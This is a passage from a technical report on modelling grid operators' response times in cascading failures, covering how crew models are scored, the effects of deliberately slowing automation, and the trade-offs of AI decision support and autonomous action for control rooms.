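4. Crews do the exercises, and independent assessors score the predictions.

Failure must be defined carefully. The Halden study counted every crew as successful in the base tube rupture, although the slowest took 1,312 seconds and the limit was 1,200. If assessors made such a decision after seeing the predictions, they could change the score.

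For response times, the assessors can use the logarithm of the earlier likelihood formula for completed and cut-off responses:

S = Σ ln f(tᵢ) + Σ ln[1 − F(cⱼ)]

A higher score is better, and here nobody may change the parameters to improve the fit.

A test should compare the distribution of crew times as well as the average, because the slowest crews may decide whether a cascade spreads. Suppose that two models both predict a median of 10 minutes, one with σ = 0.28 and the other with σ = 0.6. The narrower model predicts that only 5% of crews will need more than about 16 minutes. If four of fourteen crews do, that is strong evidence against the model, because such a result would occur only about 0.4% of the time if it were correct. The wider model predicts that about three of the fourteen will take that long.

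The Brier score is a simple measure for actions. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability of failure and o is 1 if the crew failed and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. ADS-IDAC predicted a 12.18% probability of failure for the complex tube rupture, and seven of fourteen crews failed. Its prediction would therefore score 0.39, if the simulation also counts a late isolation as a failure. Assessors should score wrong actions separately from missing ones, because a model could predict the right number of failures but the wrong type, such as operators freezing when they actually disconnect the wrong line.

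Once a real crew does something that the simulated crew didn't, the two exercises develop differently, and later comparisons mean little. The assessors could instead give the model the actual state of the grid after each action and have it predict the crew's next action. They should also run the model from start to finish without these corrections, because small errors may add up over a whole exercise.

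A crew model with detailed psychology should have to predict the results of these exercises better than a simple model, such as a lognormal delay with a fixed chance of error.

If 15 of 60 responses were late, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 38%, and the range would be wider if the same few crews were slow every time. These data would be enough to reject a model in which operators are always on time, but probably not to choose between two reasonable models of fallible operators.

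## What do simulations show when automation is slowed on purpose?

Clearer alarms and better training make operators faster or more accurate. A designer can also slow the automation to give operators more time or let the system recover by itself. Researchers have tested this mainly in simulated financial markets and much less in simulated grids.

### Four ways to slow an automatic system

The interventions change different rules in a simulation:

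| Intervention | Rule in the model | Market example | Grid example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause at a threshold | If a quantity changes by more than a set amount, block actions for a set time | Circuit breaker, which halts trading | Blocking automatic reconnection after a disturbance |
| Minimum delay | Wait for a set time before each action | Minimum resting time before a trader can cancel an order | Longer relay timer, ride-through rule |
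| Limit on the rate of change | Allow only so much change per minute | Cap on the size and frequency of orders | Ramp limit on a plant or a large customer |
| Human approval | Wait for the operator's response time, then act only if the operator agrees | A trader confirms a large sale | An operator confirms a disconnection |

The modeller also has to decide what happens during the wait. A market can collect new orders during a pause or reject them. If the original problem disappears during the delay, a relay can cancel its action or carry it out anyway.

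### A pause that lets the market refill

In *Market microstructure design and flash crashes*, Brewer, Cvitanic and Plott (2013) simulated a market in which buyers and sellers each sent 100 orders a second. Each order had a random price between 1 and 100, so supply and demand balanced at about 50. Unmatched orders waited in the order book. At 150 seconds the researchers added one huge sell order, which used up the waiting offers to buy and caused a flash crash, a sudden fall in price that soon reverses.

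Without intervention, the price recovered from the crash almost at once, but the order book took about 140 seconds to regain its earlier depth, and until then the price could easily fall again. A batch auction collects all the orders that arrive in an interval and trades them at a single price. With one batch auction every second, the price still crashed, but the book recovered in about 75 seconds. Batching lets orders near the balance price trade with each other, which leaves the others in the book as a cushion.

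A 10-second halt helped much less when the exchange turned away new orders and kept the existing order book. The book was as lopsided after the halt as before it, and took another minute or two to recover. When the exchange collected orders during the pause, the missing offers to buy had begun to return by the time trading resumed.

The evidence on minimum resting times is mixed. When the simulated traders switched to orders that lasted only a millisecond, trading slowed and prices scattered towards 0 and 100. But very fast orders to buy at 48 and sell at 52 did no visible harm. Brewer and colleagues conclude that minimum resting times may not help much against flash crashes.

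None of these traders change their orders in response to the price or the rules, so the simulation can't show panic or attempts to get around a rule. The researchers also warn that if the asset really has become less valuable, an intervention only delays the fall to its new price.

### Fewer crashes, slower recoveries

*Market Stability vs. Market Resilience* (Jacob Leal and Napoletano, 2016) simulates a market in which crashes arise from the traders' own behaviour. Slow traders follow a schedule, while high-frequency traders act whenever the last price change exceeds a threshold. Each of the 50 runs covers 1,200 one-minute trading sessions. A flash crash is a price fall of at least 5% followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. Flash crashes occurred an average of 4.6 times per run and lasted about 7 minutes each, but none occurred without high-frequency traders.

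The researchers tested two circuit breakers, both with a 5% threshold and a five-minute pause. The one that halted trading after the price had fallen lengthened the average crash from 7.1 to 13.3 minutes, though the pause itself could account for five of the six extra minutes. The researchers call the effect on volatility negligible, but volatility fell from 0.016 to 0.010, a difference of more than two and a half standard errors.

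The other breaker acted before the new price took effect and eliminated flash crashes. This was almost guaranteed, because the breaker blocked the same 5% fall that the researchers used to define a crash.

They also banned high-frequency traders from cancelling orders, so those orders stayed in the book until they were filled or expired. The last column below is the product of the two averages before it.

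| Order lifetime | Crashes per run | Average duration | Approximate time in crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes, cancelling allowed | 4.6 | 7.1 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 1 minute, no cancelling | 7.1 | 9.5 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 3 minutes, no cancelling | 1.6 | 10.5 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 5 minutes, no cancelling | 1.1 | 13.9 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 20 minutes, no cancelling | 1.0 | 26.3 minutes | 26 minutes |
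| 40 or 60 minutes, no cancelling | None | – | – |

High-frequency traders cause the crashes in this model, but they also help to end them by quickly placing new orders. With a long minimum order lifetime, their old orders stay in the book at crash prices, which slows recovery. A trader who needs to sell during a crash may prefer four short crashes to one that lasts 26 minutes, even though the total crash time is slightly lower with the long minimum lifetime.

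The one-minute ban made crashes more frequent, so a small delay can be worse than none, at least in this model. With one-minute orders that traders could cancel, there were only 4.7 crashes per run.

Part of the improvement at longer lifetimes could come from the definition of a flash crash, which excludes falls that take more than 30 minutes to reverse. But at lifetimes of 40 and 60 minutes, volatility also dropped to 0.002, the same as without high-frequency traders, so the market probably was calmer. The shortest delay in this model is one minute, so we can infer little from it about resting times of a fraction of a second.

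### Traders who act before the pause

In neither of these models do traders anticipate a pause. Real traders know the threshold, and they may rush to sell before it traps them. Suppose a trader expects to lose L by being unable to trade during a halt, and selling now costs c. If the chance of a halt is p, selling early pays when

pL > c

If L is 4% of the trader's holding and c is 1%, the trader sells once the chance of a halt exceeds 25%. Those sales lower the price further. If they raise the chance of a halt to 40%, traders with selling costs of up to 1.6% will sell too. A longer halt probably makes L larger and the rush to sell stronger.

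MIT Sloan describes a mathematical model in which volatility rises sharply as the price approaches the threshold for a trading halt, and the chance of a halt grows faster and faster. Traders call this the magnet effect. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Market Behaviors under the Stock Index Circuit Breaker using an Agent-based Approach*, also found that tight thresholds make different kinds of traders behave more alike, which triggers more halts.

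A study of real halts, however, found that traders tended to hold back just before a halt and that selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Global Trading reports that the study, by the exchanges' trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, was prompted by the four market-wide halts in the United States in March 2020. Four halts in one month are a small sample, and the exchanges have an interest in the result, but a modeller shouldn't assume that traders will rush to trade before a halt. The simulation should be run with and without that behaviour.

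### Slowing the sellers and speeding up the brake

A cap on order size limits how fast a seller can push the price down. The large seller in the 2010 Flash Crash reportedly kept its orders below 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) simulates such a seller, varying the cap and the time between orders. Crashes became more likely with larger orders and shorter gaps. For any given gap, crashes almost never happened when the cap was below a critical level. However, a cap tied to volume loosens when panic selling raises the volume.

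Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, simulated a newer kind of automatic trader, an agent that uses a large language model to decide what to sell. They recorded the decisions of three such models and let hundreds of agents trade on them, normally deciding once every 240 seconds. In one test, an outside shock lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents. The following results are for 400 agents using one of the models, DeepSeek:

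| Time between decisions | Deepest fall in price |
|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 17.3% |
| 120 seconds | 24.6% |
| 60 seconds | 35.9% |

Slower decisions gave the market more time to absorb each wave of sales. Spreading the sales out had a similar effect. After a fake news headline, 200 agents crashed the market in about 90% of runs when each sold everything in one order, and in none when each split its sale into four orders. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run even when they split their orders, so splitting only raised the number of agents needed for a crash.

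The fake headline did not trigger the trading pause that American exchanges use for individual stocks in any of 300 runs. The pause compares the price with a five-minute average, and the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. The outside shock did trigger the pause, which reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%.

An automatic freeze worked better, cutting the average fall after the headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. It blocked the agents' orders when the price moved by more than three times its normal variation within a minute. But it also stopped agents unnecessarily in a calm hour, between 0 and 2.4 times on average, depending on the model.

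The results also depended on what the automatic limit made agents do. Agents that stopped trading after losing 3% didn't deepen the outside shock. When they sold their holdings at that point instead, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their limit. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line can spread failures in the same way.

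### Delaying a disconnection and delaying protection

Whether a grid device should be slowed also depends on what it does. A data centre that switches to its own generators after a brief dip in voltage protects itself but suddenly removes a large load from the grid. If it waited a little longer, the dip might end before it switched. But load shedding prevents a collapse, so delaying it can be disastrous.

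A ride-through rule sets a minimum delay for the first kind of device. Suppose a short circuit lowers the voltage for 0.1 seconds. A data centre that disconnects after 0.05 seconds leaves the grid, but one that must wait 0.2 seconds stays connected and resets its timer when the voltage recovers. An operator could not act in that time and does not need to. The modeller still has to decide whether the timer resets after every dip, which matters when faults repeat, as in the six short circuits in 82 seconds in 2024.

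PJM (2026) reports that data centres drawing nearly 3,900 MW switched to their own generators on 22 July 2026 after a routine disturbance. This is probably the event that Savalia put at 3,000 MW. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November PJM proposed ride-through rules for computer loads above 50 MW and NERC filed a separate proposal. PJM says its rules would have reduced the effects of the July event, but it gives no simulation to support this.

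Such a simulation would run the same short circuits twice, once with the data centres' present settings and once with the proposed ones. This is difficult because grid companies often don't know the present settings. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, NERC found that grid models could not predict how 77% of the data centre load it assessed would behave during a disturbance.

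PJM also plans to develop ramp limits. If 3,900 MW of load could change by only 200 MW a minute, the change would take almost 20 minutes, and about half of it would remain when the median operator in the illustration responded after 10 minutes. Ramp limits suit planned changes and data centres returning to the grid from their own generators, but they can't help a data centre whose voltage is already too low for its computers. They also do harm when they slow a correction, as with the power plant in the earlier example that needed 20 minutes to relieve an overloaded line.

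To see how little delay load shedding can tolerate, take a grid that has just lost some of its supply. Before the generators' governors respond, its frequency falls at a rate of about

(ΔP/S) × f₀/(2H)

where ΔP/S is the shortage as a share of the generators' capacity, f₀ the normal frequency, and H the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning generators could supply their full output. With f₀ at 50 hertz, H at 5 seconds and a shortage of 25%, about as severe as Italy's in 2003, the frequency falls by 1.25 hertz a second. If load shedding starts at 49 hertz and power plants disconnect at 47.5, there are only 1.2 seconds between the two. A half-second timer fits into that gap, but adding one more second doesn't. With a shortage of 5%, the gap is 6 seconds.

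Relays on power lines are harder to sort into helpful and harmful, because the same relay can be either. In August 2003, distance relays disconnected three healthy lines carrying very heavy flows. A longer delay might have kept those lines in service, but it could also let a real short circuit destroy equipment. A simulation could lengthen the delay only for readings that heavy flow can produce, and keep the fast response for readings that only a short circuit can produce.

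### When the extra time reaches the operator

If an automatic device waits longer, the operator gains time only until something physical fails. The window is therefore the shorter of the two times:

w = min(w_device, w_physical)

The operator in the earlier examples rarely acts within 90 seconds. The effect of extending the device's delay to 15 minutes depends strongly on the physical limit. The last column assumes that the operator has a useful remedy and chooses it 80% of the time.

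| Device waits | Physical limit | Operator acts in time | In time and correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 15 minutes | 1.5 minutes | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 12% | 10% |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 75% | 60% |

In the Iberian blackout, the operators were still connecting shunt reactors by hand when the last cascade began. Making power plants wait a few more seconds before disconnecting would hardly have helped those operators, though it might have given automatically switched reactors time to connect.

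Waiting also does harm if the operator doesn't act. Suppose that disconnecting an overloaded line at once cuts off 500 MW of supply. If the automation waits, the loss is only 50 MW when the operator succeeds, but 700 MW when the operator fails and the line is damaged. Waiting therefore lowers the expected loss to 310 MW if the operator has a 60% chance of success, but raises it to 635 MW if the chance is 10%.

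The general condition is that waiting helps if

s > (L_late − L_now) / (L_late − L_success)

where s is the operator's chance of acting in time and correctly, and the three losses are those just described. Here the right side is 31%. If waiting causes no extra damage, it is zero, and any chance of success makes the delay worthwhile. If the operator has no useful action, s is zero: the delay changes nothing when waiting is harmless and makes matters worse when it isn't. The exception is trouble that clears by itself, such as a brief voltage dip, where a delay can help without an operator.

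### Approval or veto

Requiring an operator to approve an automatic action delays it by the operator's whole response time. None of the market and grid simulations above tests such an approval step, but the earlier formulas give a rough idea of when it would help.

Suppose 10% of a device's proposed actions are wrong, and an operator who responds in time blocks 80% of the wrong ones and approves all the right ones. If the operator is late, the device does nothing. Approval then prevents many wrong actions but also loses some necessary ones. It reduces the expected loss only if a wrong action is much more harmful than a missed one:

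| Time available | A wrong action must cost at least |
|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | 9 times as much as a missed one |
| 15 minutes | 2.6 times as much |
| 30 minutes | 0.4 times as much |

Load shedding is clearly a poor candidate for deliberate slowing, because it must happen within seconds and a missed action can black out the whole grid. Reconnecting a line after a disturbance is a better candidate, since it can often wait.

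A veto rule reverses the default, so the device acts at the end of the window unless the operator objects. With a 15-minute window, the same operator would stop 60% of the wrong actions, compared with 85% under an approval rule, but no necessary action would come too late. The window must end before the physical limit, while the device's action can still work.

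## Does AI advice give operators enough time?

An approval or veto rule doesn't change how long the operator needs to think. Decision support is meant to shorten that time by grouping alarms, suggesting a diagnosis or proposing a remedy, and newer tools use AI for all three. But operators need time to read and check the advice, so the gain depends on how often the advice is right and what they do when it is wrong.

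### What advice can shorten and what it adds

NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, divides the operator's work into monitoring the grid, reading alarms, identifying the failure, recalling a similar case, testing remedies in a simulation and issuing instructions. AI advice could speed up every step before the instructions. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) reports that operators mostly explore solutions by hand and check them in a simulation tool, so the search for a remedy may offer the largest time saving.

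Advice does little to shorten the telephone call to a neighbouring company or the time power plants need to change their output. If detection, diagnosis, decision, communication and execution each take an operator 2 minutes, the whole response takes 10. If advice cuts diagnosis and decision from 4 minutes to 1 but takes 2 minutes to check, the total falls only to 9 minutes. An operator who checks the advice, disagrees and starts again needs 12 minutes. Acting on wrong advice takes even longer, because the operator then has to notice the mistake and undo it on a grid that may have lost another line.

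### One engineer and an early assistant

In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tested a neural-network assistant called ACAT (AI-Based Contingency Action Tool) in a simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). ACAT proposes a sequence of actions to clear the overloads and other violations that a possible equipment failure would cause.

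The study had one participant, a research engineer with control room experience, who played several control room roles at once. After a training session, he solved six scenarios both with and without ACAT, in trials of about 10 minutes. He never saw the same scenario twice on the same day.

He was slightly faster on average without ACAT, but the difference was not statistically significant. His heart rate suggested a slightly higher mental load early in the trials with ACAT. He often disregarded its advice, and his average ratings for different aspects of trust in it ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, but operators know substations by name, so he had to translate its advice before using it. Some of its proposals also differed from normal operating practice.

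The result can't show how much time good advice saves, because the participant rarely used the advice and also got faster as he learned the simulated grid. The study had only one participant and tested an early prototype, so it is most useful as a warning that a simulation shouldn't assume operators accept advice just because it appears on the screen.

### Faster on simple faults, but not in an alarm flood

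The best measurements come from a simulated chemical plant. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed data from 87 of them. One group worked with a basic alarm system. A second also had alarm prioritisation, a third had on-screen procedures as well, and a fourth had all of this plus AI advice, which warned of a fault early, explained its likely consequences and listed the steps to correct it. Comparing the third and fourth groups therefore isolates the effect of the advice.

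In two simpler scenarios, participants with AI advice reacted sooner and brought the plant back to normal faster. Both times were measured from the start of the fault, so part of the gain may have come from the early warning rather than quicker thinking. In a model, the early warning would lengthen the time available, while quicker thinking would shorten the response time.

In the third scenario, participants faced a flood of alarms while trying to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a worker outside the control room could repair the cooling system. The only significant effect of AI advice was that participants acknowledged more alarms. Alarm prioritisation helped more in this scenario. Participants who had it made fewer errors and kept the reactor under control for longer than those with the basic system. The researchers made 31 comparisons between those two groups, so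 one or two would probably look significant by chance. The difference in errors could be due to chance, but the difference in time is less likely to be (p = 0.002).

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports an earlier analysis from the same simulator, with two groups of about two dozen people each. Those with AI advice were faster but scored lower on situation awareness, and they had trouble following the advice precisely in the alarm flood. Their overall performance score was also lower, which is odd because the score depended on recovery time and they recovered faster. If the loss of awareness is real, a simulated operator who uses advice to handle one problem quickly should perhaps start the next with a less accurate picture of the system.

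### Tools in real control rooms, and plans for more

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and much of the German one, already uses GridOptions, a tool that proposes several plans for avoiding overloads within the next 24 hours for the operator to choose from. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who use it. The operators scored 90% on a set of 11 small tasks, with help counting as partial success, and their trust in AI tools averaged 69 out of 100. The test didn't measure how quickly they resolved overloads or include any poor advice, so it provides no values for a cascade model.

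Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose a version of the AI advice tool for emergencies. The operator would limit the search to one region and to plans the tool could find within five minutes, then choose one. No measurements yet show that this design is an improvement. A five-minute search would use a third of the time operators had to relieve the overloaded Swiss line in 2003.

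Language-model assistants are at an even earlier stage. Several, including Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind, leave the calculations to conventional software because a language model can produce a plausible but false number. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an assistant that can use only nine approved tools. It lists the source of every figure in its answer and reports missing measurements as missing instead of treating them as zero. Listing the sources could help operators check an answer faster, but they still have to decide whether the assistant ran the right calculation.

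*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) says that an assistant could significantly reduce the time grid studies take, but presents this as an expectation, not a result. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, December 2025) reported that leading language models did poorly when EPRI tested them on questions for grid professionals. Newer models have since replaced those, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants. Even if an assistant can answer correctly, an operator may not receive and apply the answer in time.

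PNNL has moved from ACAT to language models and related methods. Its *Connecting Minds* (2025) sets out possible uses and requirements. AZoM, a science news site, reports that in 2026 the laboratory announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services to test AI tools in the control room simulator it used for ACAT. The aims include sorting data for operators and helping them make decisions during storms, wildfires and attacks, but the announcement includes no response times.

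The European project AI4REALNET has also prepared a method for testing such tools. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, lists 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, with separate protocols for workload and trust. For a cascade model, the most useful trials would include wrong advice and record when each operator accepted, rejected or corrected it.

### What happened when more companies had AI in RAND's model

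AI tools that work well for one user may interfere with each other when many use them. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) explored this in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper for RAND, an American research institute. They use "operators" to mean companies that generate electricity or supply it to groups of customers, not people in a control room.

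Each company in the model chooses how much power to produce or take. It seeks its own best payoff but pays a penalty when total supply and demand don't match. At each step the program picks one company, which chooses action a with probability

Pr(a) = e^(Tu(a)) / Σ e^(Tu(a′))

where u(a) is the payoff from the action, T sets how strongly the company favours better actions, and the sum covers all the actions it can consider. Even a very bad action keeps a small probability.

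The researchers gave companies with AI one advantage at a time: a wider choice of actions, more frequent turns, fewer communication failures or a stronger preference for the best action. To test the wider choice, they gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 companies of each type, and also to six generators alone or six suppliers alone. They ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

Only the wider choice of actions led to worse results as the number of AI companies grew; giving them more frequent turns did not. With a few AI companies, the grid settled close to its best overall score, near zero. With more of them, more runs ended in a much worse state, scoring about −4.5 million.

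The researchers suggest that rare, large mistakes were the cause. A company without AI could make only small changes, so the next companies could correct its errors. A company with AI could occasionally make a change too large for the others to offset.

A wider choice of actions raises this risk quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that each bad action is a thousand times less likely to be chosen than the best one. With 4 bad actions available, a company picks one of them about 0.4% of the time. With 100, it does so about 9% of the time, and some of those actions are much further from the best one.

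The result depends heavily on how the researchers defined AI. Companies with AI behaved like all the companies in the original model, while those without it could take only small steps. Adding AI companies therefore moved the simulation back towards the original model, which also slipped into the worse state when the researchers ran it. They could not fully reproduce the original study's results. Companies in the model don't interpret anything, although RAND says in its summary for general readers that those without AI struggled to make sense of unexpected moves.

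The model doesn't include line failures or deadlines, or measure time in minutes, so it can't show whether AI makes cascades more likely. But it suggests that a cascade simulation should vary the size of the actions AI can propose as well as the AI's speed.

### How a shorter average can hide more late responses

A trial that reports only average response times could make harmful advice look helpful. Without advice, the illustrative operator from the earlier sections (median 10 minutes, σ = 0.6) takes 12 minutes on average and misses a 12-minute deadline 38% of the time.

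Now suppose the operator responds in 2 minutes when the advice is right and 15 minutes when it is wrong, because the operator needs time to discover and correct the mistake. If the advice is wrong half the time, the mean response time falls to 8.5 minutes, but 50% of responses miss the deadline.

| Deadline | Late without advice | Late with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 88% | 50% |
| 12 minutes | 38% | 50% |
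| 16 minutes | 22% | 0% |

The same advice helps when the deadline is very short or long. It does harm only when the deadline is between 10 and 15 minutes, which is often enough time for the operator to finish unaided but not enough to recover from a wrong start.

Advice that is wrong half the time is an extreme case, but a lower error rate can also shorten the mean response time while making more responses late. If the advice is wrong a fraction e of the time, the mean is 2 + 13e minutes and a fraction e of responses miss the 12-minute deadline. Advice shortens the mean if e is below about 77%, but reduces the share of late responses only if e is below 38%. A simulation should therefore draw one response time for right advice and another for wrong advice, instead of shortening every response by the average saving.

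### Modelling overreliance

The operator in that example always discovers the mistake. Real operators may follow wrong advice, or reject right advice as the ACAT participant may sometimes have done. A simple model needs three probabilities: e, that the advice is wrong; r, that the operator follows wrong advice; and u, that the operator rejects right advice. If checking takes c minutes and the window is w, then

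P(correct and in time) = (1 − e)(1 − u) + [(1 − e)u + e(1 − r)] F(w − c)

P(wrong action) = er

F is the chance that an operator who rejects the advice and works alone will finish in the time left. The formula assumes that correct advice always works in time if accepted, and that operators make no mistakes of their own.

Suppose the operator has 15 minutes to act, checking the advice takes 2 minutes, and the operator performs as in the earlier examples when working alone. The advice is wrong 10% of the time, and the operator follows half of the wrong advice and rejects a fifth of the right advice. Success rises from 75% without advice to 87% with it, and late responses fall from 25% to 8%, but 5% of cases now end in a wrong action. The advice is worthwhile unless a wrong action does more than about 3.5 times as much damage as a late response.

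r is the hardest value to set. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias (trusting automated advice too readily) and four that did not. The evidence for this bias was much weaker among experts doing tasks from their own work, so a rate measured on paid online participants would probably be too high for experienced grid operators under normal conditions.

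Operators may rely more on AI advice in an emergency. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that people judging medical images relied more on AI under time pressure, although automation bias wasn't their main problem overall. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people working with AI suggestions corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

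A cascade model could therefore let r rise as the time left shrinks or as checking gets harder, and test a wide range of values. It should also include problems the AI fails to report. An operator who waits for a warning that never comes starts the response late, even without following any wrong advice. This happened to the Ohio operators in 2003 when their alarms stopped working.

### Unfamiliar events

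Advice is probably least reliable in events unlike those its developers used for training and testing. Using one average error rate hides this. Suppose that 95% of events are familiar and the advice is wrong in 2% of them, but it is wrong in half of the unfamiliar ones. With the other values as before:

| Event | Success without advice | Success with advice | Wrong action with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
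| Familiar | 75% | 92% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar, operator as fast as usual | 75% | 63% | 25% |
| Unfamiliar, operator's median doubled to 20 minutes | 32% | 48% | 25% |

If operators are as fast as usual in unfamiliar events, success would rise from 75% to 91% in a trial with the normal mix of events. But more than half of the wrong actions would come from the 5% of events that are unfamiliar, and those events may well include large cascades.

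The last row complicates this because people also struggle with unfamiliar events. Fallible advice may still help an operator who would otherwise almost certainly be late. But months of good advice on familiar problems could make operators less suspicious of it. If they followed wrong advice 80% of the time instead of 50%, wrong actions in unfamiliar events would rise to 40%.

### Errors shared by several control rooms

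Neighbouring control rooms may use the same AI model or receive the same faulty measurement. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) notes that missing or wrong data can be common in real grids and that small input changes can mislead AI systems. A simulation that draws errors separately for each control room would treat these shared errors as unrelated.

Take three control rooms whose advice is wrong 10% of the time, with operators who independently follow half of the wrong advice:

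| | Separate, independent tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| At least one room acts on wrong advice | 14% | 9% |
| All three do | 0.01% | 1.25% |

The shared tool makes an isolated mistake less likely but simultaneous mistakes a hundred times more likely. If the grid can survive one wrong action but not three, the shared tool is the more dangerous arrangement. A simulation can model this by drawing the advice error once for all the control rooms that share the tool, then drawing each crew's reaction separately.

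Even the crews' reactions may not be independent. Operators who phone a neighbour to check a surprising recommendation might hear that the neighbour received the same one and take this as confirmation. Two companies could also receive plans that are sensible separately but conflict because both rely on the same 100 MW of spare capacity. A simulator therefore has to apply both companies' actions to one grid before judging either plan.

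### Advice or autonomous action

An AI system that acts alone removes the operator's delay, but also the operator's chance to catch a mistake. GridOptions leaves both the decision and the action to people (*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, 2025). The table compares the two arrangements for the 15-minute window, using the earlier values and assuming the system acting alone is never late.

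| Arrangement | Correct and in time | Too late | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with advice that is wrong 10% of the time | 87% | 8% | 5% |
| System alone, wrong 10% of the time | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Operator with advice that is wrong 50% of the time | 63% | 12% | 25% |
| System alone, wrong 50% of the time | 50% | 0% | 50% |

At an error rate of 10%, autonomous action has the lower expected loss only if a wrong action does less than about 1.5 times as much damage as a late one. At 50%, a wrong action would have to do less than half as much damage as a late one, which is unlikely if it could start another failure.

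An operator who needs 2 minutes just to check the advice will always miss a 1.5-minute window. Data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, which is too fast for an operator to respond, even with advice. Advice can still help operators prepare for such events or recover from them.

A compromise would be to let the system make small, reversible changes and leave larger ones to the operator. In RAND's model, restricting AI companies to small steps kept the grid out of its worst state, but the final score of about −970,000 was well below the best. Researchers could use a grid simulator to look for a better limit by allowing the system progressively larger actions and recording when its mistakes become too large for operators to correct in time.
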